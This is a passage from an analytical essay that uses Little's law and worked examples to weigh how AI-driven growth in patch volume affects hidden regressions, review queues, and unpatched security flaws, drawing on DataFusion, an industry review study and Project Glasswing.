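Halving the time to discovery from three months to six weeks would cut the 630 hidden regressions to 315. Raising the catch rate before merge from 30% to 65% would have the same effect, because 105 regressions would escape each month instead of 210. Both methods prevent the same amount of steady harm, such as the wrong invoices sent to French customers. But catching a regression before the merge is much better if it does its harm at once, for example by deleting a customer's records the first time it runs. It also saves reviewers work, since each of the 105 additional regressions caught each month would otherwise need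 a follow-up fix that somebody has to review.

Little's law holds only once discoveries have caught up with arrivals. Suppose every regression takes exactly three months to find and the number escaping jumps from 50 to 210 in January:

| Month | Escape | Discovered | Hidden at the end of the month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December | 50 | 50 | 150 |
| January | 210 | 50 | 310 |
| February | 210 | 50 | 470 |
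| March | 210 | 50 | 630 |
| April | 210 | 210 | 630 |

From January to March, the company finds no more regressions than before, although the number hidden in its software has quadrupled. A manager reading the bug reports at the end of March would conclude that the agents had done no harm. In practice, some regressions take longer to find than others, so reports would rise more gradually, but still late.

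The formula requires the average time to discovery, which can be much longer than the median. In the security patches that Woo and colleagues studied, the median gap between a patch and its supplement was 64 days, but the average was 168. At 50 faults a month, the formula gives about 105 hidden faults using the median and about 276 using the average. Both gaps measure time to repair, which is longer than time to discovery. *Who Finishes the Job?* stopped tracking after 30 days, so it can't be used to calculate an average.

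Regressions that take a long time to find can make up most of those still undiscovered at any given time. Suppose that of the 50 regressions escaping each month, people find 40 after one month and 10 after eleven months. The average is three months, so 150 are undiscovered at any time, and 110 of those are the slow ones. Finding the slow ones twice as fast would reduce the total by 55, compared with 20 for the quick ones. A better crash alarm mostly helps with the quick ones. To find the slow ones sooner, a company would have to look for faults nobody has reported, for example by comparing the old program's results with the new one's.

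### When patches outrun reviewers

A project that gets more work than its reviewers can handle may let the queue grow, review each patch less carefully, or leave known flaws unfixed. Less careful review raises the number of regressions. The other two leave users exposed to old bugs for longer.

#### The queue grows

DataFusion mostly let its queue grow, from about 300 open pull requests in the summer to 500 in October. The Apache Software Foundation's *DataFusion* (2026), a collection of the project's reports to the foundation's board, shows that the project added an average of 7.8 commits a day to its main code in February and early March. If each commit is one pull request and the pace hasn't changed, 500 open pull requests would take about 64 days to merge, compared with 38 days for the 300 open in the summer. Maintainers also close many pull requests without merging them, so the actual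 wait may be shorter.

The project had 44 committers, who can merge changes, in March 2025 and 56 a year later. That is a 27% increase, while the queue grew by two thirds in a few months. The March 2026 report attributed the growing number of pull requests in need of review to AI tools and the growth of the community. But the shortage of reviewers predates the recent surge, since the March 2025 report already said that the project struggled with review capacity "as always".

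If reviewers stay as careful as before, a longer queue doesn't cause regressions, but it delays sound fixes for users. A patch that has waited two months may also no longer fit the surrounding code, so somebody has to test it again.

#### Review thins

He and colleagues studied a company that kept merging pull requests while the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68% and the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The effect on the share of regressions caught in review depends on how good each kind of review is, which nobody measured.

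Suppose a human review catches half of all regressions, an AI review catches a third, and their mistakes are unrelated. The company would have missed about 52% of regressions before and 48% afterwards, because the additional AI reviews would slightly more than replace the missing human ones. With 3.1 times as many changes, 2.8 times as many regressions would still escape review. If the remaining human reviews had also become hurried and caught only a quarter of regressions, the company would miss 60%, and 3.6 times as many would escape.

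Flat revert shares fit the first case better, but the second fits almost as well, and a coarse measure could easily fail to distinguish them. In both cases, most of the increase comes from volume. This response benefits users by getting them fixes sooner.

#### Fixes wait

In Project Glasswing, much of the waiting happens before there is a patch to review. Of the flaws Anthropic had reported to maintainers, 4,458 had no known patch by November 2. At the rate since May of just over three patches a day, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear that backlog, even with no new reports. Little's law can't give an average wait here because reports arrive more than six times as fast as patches, so the backlog keeps growing.

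Some reports in the backlog won't need a patch. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports without an outside check, so some will be wrong, and maintainers will decide that some of the real flaws aren't worth fixing. The growth in reports since May is also approximate, because Anthropic removed duplicates and some withdrawn findings from the November total.

There is also a backlog of flaws that haven't been reported to maintainers. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws by November, and Anthropic had passed on only 1,862 of them. The remaining 4,100 or so include duplicates, but many are real flaws that nobody has had time to report. Even after a flaw is patched, users remain exposed until they install the patch.

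If maintainers patched all 4,458 flaws and their patches failed as often as those in Li and Paxson's study, about 214 patches would cause a regression and about 330 would be incomplete. Leaving the flaws unpatched would avoid those regressions, but when the flaws are serious, fixing the rest is well worth these failures. Anthropic argued in May that models like Mythos Preview make flaws much quicker and cheaper to find and exploit, which makes each month of waiting more dangerous.

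#### Choosing between regressions and unfixed bugs

Suppose a project receives 100 bug fixes a month, of which 10 contain a regression. Its reviewers can read 60 fixes carefully and catch 80% of the faulty ones among them, or skim all 100 and catch 40%. They merge every sound fix they look at.

| | Read 60 carefully | Skim all 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sound fixes merged | 54 | 90 |
| Regressions that escape | 1.2 | 6 |
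| Fixes left waiting | 40 | 0 |

Skimming gives users 36 more sound fixes and 4.8 more regressions each month, or 7.5 fixes for each regression. It is the better choice only if an average regression does less than 7.5 times as much harm as an average unfixed bug.

A regression could easily be that much worse than a minor bug, because people have usually found a way around an old bug but rely on the feature that a regression breaks. Many of DataFusion's pull requests solved problems that nobody had, so leaving them in the queue did users little harm, while a patch that made queries return wrong results could have done a lot. When a flaw lets a stranger take over a server, it is usually better to merge a fix quickly. A project can therefore do better than either column by reviewing the most serious fixes first and letting the trivial ones wait.
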